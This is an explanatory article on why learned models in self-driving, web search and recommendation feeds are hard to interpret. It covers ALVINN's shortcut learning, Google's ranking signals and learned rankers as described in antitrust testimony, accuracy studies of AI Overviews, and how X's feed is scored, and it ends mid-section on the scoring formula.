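# AI systems in search, recommendation and self-driving whose inner workings are poorly understood

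## What engineers know about a learned model and what they do not

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Search engines use learned models to order their results, social media services use them to choose which posts a person sees, and self-driving cars use them to recognise what is on the road and, in some designs, to decide how to steer. People write the code that trains and runs the model, but nobody writes the rule that the finished model uses to turn an input into an output, and in a large model nobody can read that rule from the numbers. Engineers call such a model opaque, or a black box, because they can observe its inputs and outputs but not why a given input produces a given output.

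The builders of an opaque model still know a great deal about it, and the phrase "black box" tends to hide how much.

### Written rules and adjusted numbers

Changgi Lee and Philippe Crist divide artificial intelligence into two traditions in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body on transport policy. In symbolic reasoning, people enter the rules explicitly. In machine learning, an algorithm derives its own rules from patterns in data, guided by a quantity its designers want it to maximise or minimise, such as collision risk.

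Early self-steering vehicles show the difference between programmed and learned systems, because engineers built both kinds at about the same time. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues wrote software that tracked features a programmer had chosen, such as the lines on the road, and their vehicle reached 60 miles per hour on the autobahn. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, listed the work that this approach requires for every new kind of road. A programmer has to decide which features matter, write detectors that find them in the image, and write a procedure that converts their positions into a steering direction. Pomerleau's own system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), replaced all of that work with training.

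ALVINN was a neural network, a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights on their connections, adds them up, and passes on a result. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau's doctoral thesis (1992), describes the standard design. A camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, supplied 960 input units. Each input unit was connected to all four intermediate, or "hidden", units, and each hidden unit was connected to all 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had 3,960 connection weights (960 × 4 plus 4 × 30), a tiny number by present standards.

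To train the network, a person drove while the computer took in the camera image and the position of the steering wheel. The target for each image was a small hill of activity across the 30 outputs, centred on the direction the driver had chosen:

x_i = e^(−d_i² / 10)

Here x_i is the target value for output unit i, and d_i is that unit's distance from the correct direction. If the correct direction fell halfway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, their outer neighbours 0.80, the next pair 0.54, and units further out had lower targets still. The program compared the network's outputs with these targets and used back-propagation to find which way to change each weight to reduce the difference. Pomerleau also used software to shift every image sideways, by up to 1.75 metres in either direction, and corrected the steering target to match. A competent driver stays near the centre of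 the lane, so without this step the network would have had no examples of a vehicle that had drifted off centre. After about 50 rounds of training on a rolling set of 200 images, which took about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer by itself.

Pomerleau never wrote down what a road looks like. Engineers still train models in broadly this way, with vastly more numbers. In the 2017 Scientific American article *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared a network to a box with millions of knobs. In 2023 the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described billions or trillions of adjustable parameters and quintillions of small adjustments in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, addressed to a US Senate subcommittee.

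### Known from the design, unknown from the design

Pomerleau knew his network's architecture because he had chosen it. He also knew its training data and its objective, which was to match the driver's steering. To measure its accuracy, he marked the centre of a 140-metre stretch of road, let the vehicle drip water from its rear axle as it drove, and measured how far the trail strayed from the marks. At 5 miles per hour, the vehicle strayed an average of 6.9 centimetres from the centre when the network steered, compared with 5.7 centimetres when a human did. A team that builds a learned model today also knows the model's architecture, training data, objective and measured accuracy.

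Pomerleau could not tell from any of this why a particular image had produced a particular steering direction, or how the network would respond to images unlike those in the training set. Accuracy on a test road is evidence of accuracy on other roads only to the extent that they resemble it. A network trained on bare roads could not drive on the same kind of road after snowfall. The reason was easy to work out in that case, because in the processed image the road looked brighter than its surroundings on ordinary days and darker when snow lay on the verges.

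The same gap can persist in systems with far better test results. Russell described his research group's work on programs that play the board game Go and are rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average human could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. He took this as a sign that such systems may sometimes only appear superior.

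Engineers can try to detect when an input is unfamiliar. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau trained a network both to steer and to reconstruct the camera image from the values of its few hidden units. Those units could encode only what was common in the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggested an unfamiliar scene. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path and ended as a two-lane street, the reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. He used the reconstruction error to slow the vehicle down and to choose between networks trained for different roads. One short stretch is weak evidence that the method works in general, and the reconstruction error doesn't explain why the network steers as it does.

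### The grass beside the road

The best-known incident with Pomerleau's system took place in 1991. As he recalled 25 years later for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he would train the network for a few minutes and then let it drive. This went well until the vehicle reached a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side, and he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. (The vehicle is a Humvee in the article, but the thesis describes the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van, and a ruggedized successor that did the highway runs.) Back in the laboratory, he tested the network's responses to many different images and found that it had been using the roadside grass to steer, which was missing at the bridge.

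Pomerleau's thesis describes the same fault more fully in highway driving. The training run covered less than two miles of highway, with a grassy median all the way. In the shrunken image, the grass appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle grew and the more the driver steered to the right. Because the triangle's size was such a good guide to the correct steering, back-propagation put large weights on the pixels in the upper corners of the image and gave little influence to the centre and bottom. A concrete barrier replaced the grass on a bridge, and a guardrail replaced it elsewhere. Pomerleau tested the network on 180 images, 32 of which contained a guardrail. The average steering error on those 32 was more than double the average for the whole set. He concluded that the network would have driven off the road and crashed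 if left to itself on that stretch.

Training had reduced the error on the examples, as Pomerleau intended. Grass predicted the driver's steering very well on those examples, and the objective included no preference for lane markings over grass. Researchers now call this pattern shortcut learning. Good test results are not enough to show what a model has learned, because on any road with a grassy median, a network that followed the grass could have scored about as well as one that followed the lane markings.

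Pomerleau first tried to fix the problem by adding random noise to every pixel of the training images, a common way to stop a network from depending on quirks in its data. This made the problem worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass plainly visible, so the retrained networks relied on the grass even more. His second attempt depended on what he had found out about which features the network was using. On three of every four presentations of a training image, the program painted in an artificial object or erased a real feature, usually near the upper corners. After that, guardrails no longer significantly increased the steering error.

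### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Pomerleau had built the system himself, could see every weight and understood the mathematics, but he still had to run experiments to find out what it was doing. An outsider who wonders why a search engine ranked one page above another has a different difficulty. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity that people often confuse. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company withholds its code, data or ranking formula to protect a commercial advantage or to make the system harder to game. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when they have it. The third comes from the models themselves. A training algorithm optimises over a very large number of quantities at once, and the result need not correspond to any chain of reasoning that a person could follow.

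Suppose a company published everything, including the code, the training data and the final value of every weight, and hired specialists to answer the public's questions. This would remove the opacity that comes from secrecy and from lack of expertise, but not the opacity that comes from scale. The International Transport Forum says of driving software that a technically competent observer who can see the code may still be unable to explain the system's decisions, and that the same can be true of its designer. Russell went further, telling the senators that deep learning systems are black boxes "because their internals are largely impossible to understand", although anyone with access can examine them.

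A complete record of the computation would not do much to explain the output either. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that a fully honest explanation would trace the firing of every node in the network, and that this audit trail would be "completely uninterpretable to a human".

When a company declines to explain a decision, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is keeping a secret or its engineers have no explanation to give. The two cases call for different remedies, because a law can compel disclosure of an explanation only if someone has one.

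### Interpretability, explainability and two design terms

Explainability concerns an AI system's outputs and interpretability concerns the parts inside it, although writers discussing the third problem often treat the two words as synonyms. Lee and Crist give formal definitions of both in the glossary to their study for the International Transport Forum. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-3 defines interpretability as the property that people can assign meanings to a system's elements or features.

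An engineer can explain some of a network's behaviour without knowing much about what its hidden units do. Pomerleau's tests showed that the missing grass was the main factor behind the swerve, which is an explanation in the ISO sense. Giving meanings to the hidden units was harder. He drew maps of the weights leading into and out of each unit. One unit, from a network trained on single-lane roads, looked like a detector for a road on the left of the image, but it also responded weakly to a road slightly right of centre. Another unit responded to roads in two separate positions. A third seemed to detect the left edge of the road, except for some strong weights at the far right of the image, which Pomerleau called puzzling. He concluded that reading weights by eye could give only a rough account, and he went on to measure how each unit responded as he moved the road across the image.

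He nevertheless listed among the central claims of his thesis that neural networks "are not just black boxes". His evidence supports the claim for a network with four hidden units, but it may not extend to networks with billions of weights. Russell noted in 2023 that hundreds of papers had tried to work out how large language models, the networks behind chatbots, function, but he still considered the models' principles of operation unknown.

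In search and recommendation, a list of numbers like the hidden units' values is called an embedding. A model uses it to represent something, such as a word, a web page, a user or a scene, so that similar things lie close together. Pomerleau described the hidden units as a compressed representation of the important features of the image, with four numbers in place of 960 encoding where the road edges and lane markers were. Modern embeddings are commonly hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Engineers can measure the distance between two embeddings and find that two pages are close, but in the terms of the German specification, the individual numbers lack assigned meanings.

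The other term, "end-to-end", describes how much of a product one model takes over. In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns raw input into the final decision, with no hand-specified stages between. For most of the history of AI, according to Russell, engineers instead broke a task into components, designed each one mathematically and put them together, and they could usually predict whether a change would improve the result. ALVINN was an early and nearly pure end-to-end system that took in an image and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau kept one hand-written step at the start, a formula that favoured the blue part of the colour image to reduce the effect of shadows. When he removed it and supplied the raw red, green and blue images, the network learned a similar weighting of the colours, though training took six times as long.

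Many products combine parts written by programmers with learned parts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses a conventional search procedure to explore a tree of possible future moves, and neural networks to choose which branches to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches. Which parts are learned affects how easily engineers can diagnose a failure. If a system like Dickmanns's had swerved at the bridge, an engineer could have looked up where the software had placed the painted lines, whereas Pomerleau had only an image, four hidden values and a steering direction to examine.

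### Learned models in other products

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, were using large neural networks in the 1990s to reconstruct the paths of particles after collisions. By 2017, according to Scientific American, deep networks ran everyday products such as Google's translations and the speech recognition in Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained an experimental network called Deep Patient on 12 years of health records from 700,000 patients. It predicted 90 different diseases, from schizophrenia to cancer, with what its developers described as very high accuracy. Joel Dudley, who worked on it, could not determine why it had made a particular diagnosis, though he could look for what patients with the same diagnosis had in common. The International Transport Forum mentions AI-based operating systems for trains, ships and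 aircraft, though its study deals mainly with road vehicles. It argues that automated driving needs stricter regulation than customer-service chatbots or warehouse robots, which it does not class as safety-critical.

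## Web search: hand-built signals, learned ranking and AI-written answers

Google Search uses both formulas written by engineers and learned models, and a lawsuit has exposed more of its inner workings than most companies publish. The US Justice Department and a group of states accused Google of illegally dominating online search. At the trial in 2023, Pandu Nayak, the company's head of search quality, explained the ranking system under oath, and a government lawyer questioned him about internal slides and newsletters. In early 2025, during the remedies phase, Nayak and another engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, each described the system in a call with James Allan, a professor acting as an expert in the case. Notes of both calls became exhibits.

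The notes from both calls may make Google's ranking look simpler than it is. Google's lawyers took part, and much of the discussion was about how easily competitors could copy the ranking if a court made Google share data. That argument is stronger if the system is simple enough to copy. But years earlier, in emails and slides written for one another, Google's engineers made much the same distinction between the parts they could understand and the parts they could not.

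### From trillions of pages to ten links

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023), Nayak described ranking as a process of culling. The web contains trillions of pages, and Google keeps hundreds of billions of them in its index. The index, like that of a book, lists the pages on which each word occurs. A typical query may match millions of pages, too many to examine in a fraction of a second. Each word's list puts the pages most likely to be relevant near the top. The software reads down the lists for the words in the query and stops when it has collected tens of thousands of pages. Quick scoring cuts these to several hundred, and more careful scoring picks the ten or so that the user sees.

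Hand-built formulas do most of the early filtering. RankBrain, the first of Google's large learned rankers, rescored only the top 20 or 30 results because running it on hundreds would have taken too much computation, as Nayak confirmed in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). RankBrain therefore could not restore a page that the earlier stages had dropped.

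### Scores that engineers can take apart

Ranking runs on signals. A signal is one measured property of a page or a query that contributes to the page's score. Google uses over 100 raw signals, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), and combines them into a smaller number of top-level signals. (In court, Nayak had put the number of signals at several hundred.)

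Kim described the basic signals in his own call, documented in the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Engineers refer to three of them as ABC, for anchors, body and clicks. Anchors are links to a page from other pages, and their wording often describes the page better than its own text does. Body means the terms in the document. Clicks originally measured how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. Together these make up most of topicality, Google's estimate of how relevant the page is to the query.

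Page quality, or Q*, is a separate top-level measure of how trustworthy a page is. It depends mostly on the site and changes little from query to query. One of its inputs is PageRank, an original Google signal that measures a page's distance from a known good source. Kim started the page quality team 17 years before the call, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic.

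According to Kim, engineers built almost every signal by hand, except RankBrain and a later model called DeepRank. An engineer looks at the data, chooses a curve and works out where its threshold should be. A common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can be written as

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the measured quantity, m is the midpoint, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. A page far below the midpoint gets almost no credit, and a page far above it gets nearly full credit. In the extreme case, the engineer picks the midpoint by eye. For most signals, Google fits the curve by regression to page content, clicks and human raters' judgments. Regression learns from examples, so "hand-crafted" signals still depend on data. But an engineer chose the shape of the curve and knows what each of its few numbers does, whereas Pomerleau had to run experiments to learn what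 the numbers in his network did.

To form a top-level signal, the program takes the logarithm of each raw signal, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this a linear combination of logarithms. The real weights remain confidential behind the redactions in the public exhibits, so the following example uses invented ones, with three signals and logarithms to base 2:

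score = 1 × log₂(topicality) + 1.5 × log₂(quality) + 1 × log₂(clicks)

Suppose page A has the values 8, 2 and 4 for the three signals, and page B has 4, 8 and 2.

| Contribution to the score | Page A | Page B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topicality | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Quality | 1.5 | 4.5 | +3 |
| Clicks | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 6.5 | 7.5 | +1 |

The table shows that page B wins by one point because of its quality value, since page A is ahead on both other signals. An engineer who thought this order was wrong would know to check page B's quality value or the weight on quality. She could also predict the effect of a correction. Doubling any page's quality value adds exactly 1.5 to its score, whatever its other values are, and lowering the weight on quality from 1.5 to 1 would leave these two pages tied at 6.

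Google's engineers have a tool that does this for real results. During the call, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into a search window and opened an internal debugger. It showed that the software had expanded "umass" to "University of Massachusetts". It also listed the ten links with a score for each top-level signal and a total, called Final IR. Another view compared any two links signal by signal.

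The debugger shows the arithmetic, but a signal may not measure what its name suggests, and clicks are the clearest example. Google's *Logging & Ranking*, an internal presentation, explains that search logs contain no explicit judgments about which results were good. Engineers start with a small set of results known to be good or bad, look at how users behaved towards them, and search for the same behaviour elsewhere. Because people are erratic, this gives them only "statistical correlations". For instance, if someone clicks on three results, all three were probably poor, since the query was likely a hard one. Nayak told Allan about an early click signal that turned out to favour whichever link Google had already placed first.

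Google's Navboost system keeps a lookup table of how many clicks each page received for each query over the previous 13 months, with separate counts by location and device type. Google found that people who typed "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer meant a publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. An engineer can look up any count in the table but has to infer why people clicked as they did.

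### Where the readable part ends

Until 2015 Google used machine learning in ranking only to set some of the numbers in formulas that engineers had designed. That changed with RankBrain, a large neural network that scored a page's relevance to a query from the text of both. It represented text as embeddings. Two queries that differed only by a synonym had similar embeddings, so what the network had learned about one carried over to the other. Nayak called it the biggest single improvement to search quality he could remember. However, it treated a query as an unordered bag of words, so it represented "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" very similarly.

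DeepRank took account of word order by using BERT, a language model that Google's researchers published in 2018. BERT adjusts each word's embedding to suit the words around it. In the sentence "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired", BERT places "it" close to "animal". If the sentence ended with "because it was too wide", "it" would be close to "road". Nayak gave the court an example from the launch report, the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google had been returning a page about filling prescriptions, and with DeepRank it returned one about whether a friend or relative could collect them.

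RankEmbed, the third learned ranker, turns the query into one embedding and the page into another. The page's score is the dot product of the two, which means that the program multiplies the first number of one by the first number of the other, does the same for the second and all the rest, and adds up the products:

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

In an invented example, a query has the embedding (2, 1, −1), page C has (3, 0, 1) and page D has (1, 4, 0). Page C scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5 and page D scores 2 + 4 + 0 = 6. Like the sum of logarithms, this sum can be split into its terms. Compared with page C, page D loses four points on the first number, gains four on the second and gains one on the third. But the three numbers, like those in any learned embedding, have no assigned meanings. An engineer who thinks page C should rank higher has no quality score to check, and a law requiring search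 engines to disclose their main ranking factors would run into the same difficulty. The formula is simple, and the opacity comes from the networks that produce the embeddings.

RankEmbed also helps retrieve pages by finding those whose embeddings lie near the query's. It is extremely fast, and Google trained it on a sample from one month of search data. Nayak's two accounts of its performance don't quite match. In court he said that the version with BERT was particularly helpful for long-tail queries, the rare ones for which Google has few clicks. The 2025 notes describe RankEmbed as good on common queries but liable to do poorly on rare ones. Both could be true if it handles rare queries better than the older methods did, but not as well as it handles common ones.

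At the trial, Kenneth Dintzer, a Justice Department lawyer, asked Nayak whether DeepRank provided language understanding or world knowledge, a distinction made in an internal newsletter. Nayak suspected that it provided some of both, because "this is what the network learned". Dintzer asked, "the black box?" Nayak replied "Exactly", and added that he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement". Nayak had a doctorate in artificial intelligence and ran the department that used the model, so neither secrecy nor lack of expertise can explain his answer.

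Google could adopt models it could not interpret because it could measure their effect on search results. About 16,000 people around the world rate results for the company. An engineer tests a new idea on perhaps 15,000 sample queries and gets a new overall score. This often requires few new ratings, since most changes affect only some of the results. One tally presented in court listed 616,386 of these experiments. Like Pomerleau's trail of water, the ratings measure a system's performance but don't reveal how it works.

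Engineers also tried to make DeepRank easier to understand. Nayak told Allan they had found that they could break its output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining these "predicted" signals with the originals improved results. Kim described eDeepRank, a system that tries to make signals from language models more transparent by splitting them into components, though he knew little about the details.

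Suppose DeepRank gave a page 5 points. Engineers could not tell why from the number alone. If they could replace it with 3 points for something like topicality and 2 for something like quality, the debugger could show these next to the hand-built signals, and engineers could spot a component that was badly out of line. They would still not know why the network had given the page 3 points for topicality. Neither set of notes describes the method or how closely the components reproduce the original score, so it is hard to judge how much easier the scores became to interpret.

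### Why the engineers held the models back

Nayak told the court that in its early years his department held a "deeply philosophical position" that engineers must understand in detail how their systems worked. Things "reliably" went wrong, and engineers who understood the system could trace a failure to its cause and fix it. Kim gave the same reason in 2025, saying that Google builds most signals by hand so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". In his call, Nayak gave the example of reports that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. The company changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first.

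Kim considered this a big advantage over Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He said Bing's engineers used machine learning to build very complex systems that were hard to repair, though he was describing a competitor's system from the outside. In Google's own comparisons, its results scored three or four points higher than Bing's on its rating scale, but the amount of data Google collected could also explain the gap. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reported that, according to the Justice Department, Google collected 16 times as much data as its closest competitor.

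In the winter of 2018–19, Google engineers debated by email how long hand-built ranking would last. On 26 December 2018 Eric Lehman wrote that a deep learning system would soon "clearly outperform Google's 20-year accumulation of relevance algorithms". He was nearly certain it would happen within five years and thought it might take only six months. By relevance he meant only whether a page and a query are about the same thing, and he thought machine learning was much less suited to other parts of ranking. BERT had just overtaken almost all earlier work on web answers, the passages Google extracts from pages and shows above the links, which surprised the team responsible. Even so, Lehman was sceptical of going "all in" on machine learning immediately, because traditional methods could still bring gains for perhaps a couple of years.

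Matthew Gray replied on 2 January, and the court exhibit is Grushetsky's *Re: thought for the holidays* (2019), sent the next day. The replies sit between Lehman's paragraphs, and the public copy has lost the indentation that would show who wrote which line. One reply, probably Gray's, urged the team to work out why it often preferred its own "artisinal" ranking to an almost end-to-end deep learning system like the one Google used for advertising. The writer wanted to give deep models the attributes behind that preference, rather than only look for ways to fit their benefits into "our current 'understandable' models". He listed four concerns: making narrow changes with predictable effects, anticipating errors, working on the system at scale, and not depending too heavily on metrics. All four concern maintaining the system rather than explaining a ranking to users or website owners.

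Even when ranking was made of readable parts, it apparently depended heavily on one of them. In another reply, someone, possibly Grushetsky, was "pretty sure" that Navboost alone did more for clicks than the rest of ranking combined, and recalled that engineers on other teams had resented it for "stealing wins".

In an internal presentation from 2019, Google gave "Still a black box" as its reason for not handing ranking over to deep learning entirely. Nayak told the judge that the learned models instead supply additional signals to ranking functions that engineers understand, and those functions balance the signals against page quality and all the other factors. In his words, this preserves "a modicum of control". An engineer can see that DeepRank's signal pushed a page up, and can reduce its influence, without knowing why the model scored the page highly.

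Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, gave a similar account on a company podcast in 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search* quotes him as saying that complex models can "function like a kind of a black box", which makes them harder to debug when search changes or a model needs replacing. SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, was one of the first places where the company used such models, because a classifier there could fail without disrupting the main ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026) reports that he called older types of model, such as linear ones, the easiest to understand and debug, and said that Google had added BERT and its successors in isolation, as new signals.

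The Justice Department argued that Google had held back AI that generates text to protect its monopoly, while Google's executives said they had been worried about factual errors and toxic content. That dispute was more about new products than about ranking. On ranking, the 2018–19 emails are stronger evidence than the testimony because the engineers were writing to each other about their own work. Their worries about debugging match what Nayak later told the court.

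### Language models in ranking since 2019

Learned models have since taken on more of the work of search. In 2021 Google introduced MUM, a language model with a thousand times as many parameters as BERT. It contributed to some 90 launches in a single year, including improvements to RankEmbed and a better detector for queries from people in a suicidal crisis, which triggers a box with helpline numbers. By the time of the trial, DeepRank was taking over more of what RankBrain had done.

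In January 2025 Nayak told Allan that Google was rethinking its whole search system "from the ground-up", giving language models a larger role in retrieval, ranking and the layout of the results page. One constraint was the time these models take to compute an answer. RankEmbed already had a leading role in FastSearch, a separate system that finds material for Google's Gemini chatbot app and for its cloud customers.

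Todorovic's remarks suggest that the older structure was still in place in the spring of 2026. He called the retrieval and ranking beneath Google's AI-written answers "the old style, the old school", though by then that presumably included models such as DeepRank. The public record does not show how much learned signals contribute to the final score. Google's engineers could measure this with their own tools, so outsiders' ignorance on this point is due to secrecy.

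Much less is public about Bing. Microsoft added a chatbot closely related to ChatGPT in February 2023, but the chatbot doesn't show how Bing orders its links. Kim's description of Microsoft's methods gives no dates. When Dintzer asked Nayak about Microsoft's use of machine learning in 2014 and 2015, Nayak could say only that he had heard there was a lot of it.

### How Google writes an answer

Google now often writes answers for users, who would otherwise have to find them on the websites it links to. An AI Overview is a summary that appears above the links without the user asking for it, and AI Mode is a chatbot inside the search page. Google receives an estimated 14 billion queries a day, according to *Google Search*, a July 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. AI Overviews have about two billion users, according to *Measuring Google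 AI Overviews* (2026).

Google produces an AI Overview in three steps. First, in query fan-out, the software identifies more queries related to the user's and runs them all in parallel. For a search such as "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets", it might search separately for compact vacuums and for ones that pick up pet hair well. Second, in retrieval, the existing search system finds and ranks pages for each query. Third, in synthesis, a language model combines titles, snippets and text from selected pages into one summary with links. AI Mode works much the same way but runs on more infrastructure of its own, accepts photos and files, and keeps track of earlier questions in the conversation.

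The links in an AI Overview make it look easier to check than it is. A researcher's citation means that the document supports the statement, but Common Sense Media points out that a link in an AI Overview means only that the system consulted the page. The model compresses and paraphrases several pages at once, and it may blend in material from its training data without readers being able to tell.

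The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives examples of errors at more than one of these steps. Asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google retrieved the right website, which listed him as a member, but made an error in synthesis and stated that there was no record of his induction. Asked when the Bob Marley Museum opened, it drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, and gave 1987 instead of 1986. A reader who follows the links can sometimes tell which step went wrong, but the links don't show why the model misread a page or gave one date rather than another.

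### How often the answers are right

Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, carried out the best-known test of AI Overviews for The New York Times. It entered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers, into Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google replaced the model behind the answers, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3. Oumi's software took a screenshot of each AI Overview, converted it to text and collected the passages it linked to. Oumi then used one AI model to judge whether the answer was correct and another to judge whether the linked passages supported each statement in it.

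Accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that about 54% of all answers were both correct and fully supported in October, compared with only about 40% in February. Readers who tried to confirm the new model's answers would therefore have failed more often.

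Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The second point has some merit, since OpenAI built the set from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, making it harder than everyday searching. Google prefers a smaller version with checked answers. Oumi responded that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points, which suggests that faulty questions do not explain much of the error rate.

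The figures on support are less reliable than those on accuracy. Oumi checked its AI judges by hand on only small samples, which for the judge of support meant 25 accurate overviews. It also could not know what text Google had supplied to Gemini. If the support for a statement was elsewhere on the linked page, or on a page that Google used but did not link to, the judge would have marked the statement as unsupported. One unsupported detail was enough for the judge to count a whole answer as unsupported, even if it answered the question correctly.

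The New York Times calculated that an error rate of this size would mean tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that every query is as hard as a SimpleQA question, so the true number is probably much lower. The Decoder noted that Oumi did not test whether people would have done any better with ordinary links.

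A larger study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, covered 55,393 queries in March and April 2026 and classed 11% of 98,020 claims as unsupported, compared with about a third of individual claims in Oumi's study. Oumi's harder questions and its narrow view of the linked pages may account for part of the difference. Even at the lower rate, an answer with five claims would have a 44% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, if each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported.

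Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, and gave both its lowest rating. Its results on simple facts were close to Oumi's. AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time on questions with known answers, and AI Mode 90% to 100%. Both were fully accurate only about three-quarters of the time on news from the previous few days.

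They did worse when a question contained a false assumption. AI Mode rejected the assumption about 80% of the time and AI Overviews only about half the time. When asked about a Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday", an AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant, but the case did not exist. SimpleQA does not measure this weakness, because every question in it has a true answer. It is also a poor measure of performance on contested subjects. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) looked at searches for topics such as "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that has attracted such theories.

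The low rating came mainly from the safety tests. For each feature, the testers identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a crisis hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews provided a hotline or referral for 58% of these prompts, and AI Mode for 77%. Google already had a crisis detector for ordinary search, as Nayak had told the court, but messages that hinted at a crisis without asking for help often didn't get a suitable response.

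Google told Axios that the testers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries", and that it could not recreate or verify the findings. The Axios article *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* also reported that Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, both connected with Google's competitors. The nonprofit says its funders have no part in testing or scoring.

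Google's failure to recreate the results is weak evidence against them, because the answers change from one search to the next. When the testers repeated identical questions about history, 43% of the repeats differed materially, for example in accuracy or depth. A screenshot of one bad answer therefore doesn't show how common such answers are. An engineer can use the debugger to see which signal put one link above another, but someone investigating a faulty AI Overview may repeat the search and get a correct answer.

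## Recommendation feeds: ranking by predicted reactions

A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social media service shows to people who have not searched for anything. A search engine can compare each page with the words of a query, but a feed has no query, so its software predicts how each person will react to each post, mostly from what that person has liked, shared or replied to before. It puts the posts with the best predicted reactions at the top.

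A quarter of American adults say social media is their main source of news, and half get news there at least sometimes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, 76% of the study's American users of X (formerly Twitter) were using the default feed, in which X's software orders the posts. The other 24% had chosen the chronological feed, which puts the newest posts from the accounts they follow at the top.

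Outsiders know most about X's feed because YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook have not released their ranking code, as PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, pointed out. TikTok has reportedly used the same basic method as X. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a December 2021 report that TikTok's software predicted how long a person would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

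### From a few thousand posts to 35

The documentation that X (2026) released with its code describes how the company assembles its "For You" feed. The software first looks up the user's recent reactions and the accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts from two systems. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. Phoenix looks for promising posts from all other accounts in the same way that Google's RankEmbed finds pages, but it uses an embedding of the user's history instead of an embedding of the query.

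Simple rules then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. A second Phoenix model predicts how the user would react to each remaining post. The software combines these predictions into a score, sorts the posts, and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, describes how each request narrows a few thousand candidate posts to the 35 that appear in the feed. Scoring leaves 50 posts, and the spare 15 replace any that fail the last check. If the user refreshes within three minutes, the software can reuse the old scores.

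Phoenix, X's ranking model, scores many candidate posts at once, but X's engineers prevented it from using one candidate when it scores another. A post's score therefore depends only on the post and the user, not on the other posts in the batch, so the system can reuse it. This also makes the model a little easier to study, since an engineer can test one post without reconstructing the rest of the batch.

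### Readable weights and unreadable probabilities

The score is a weighted sum of the predicted reactions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in a particular way, such as by liking or replying to it. Each w is a weight the company has chosen for that reaction.

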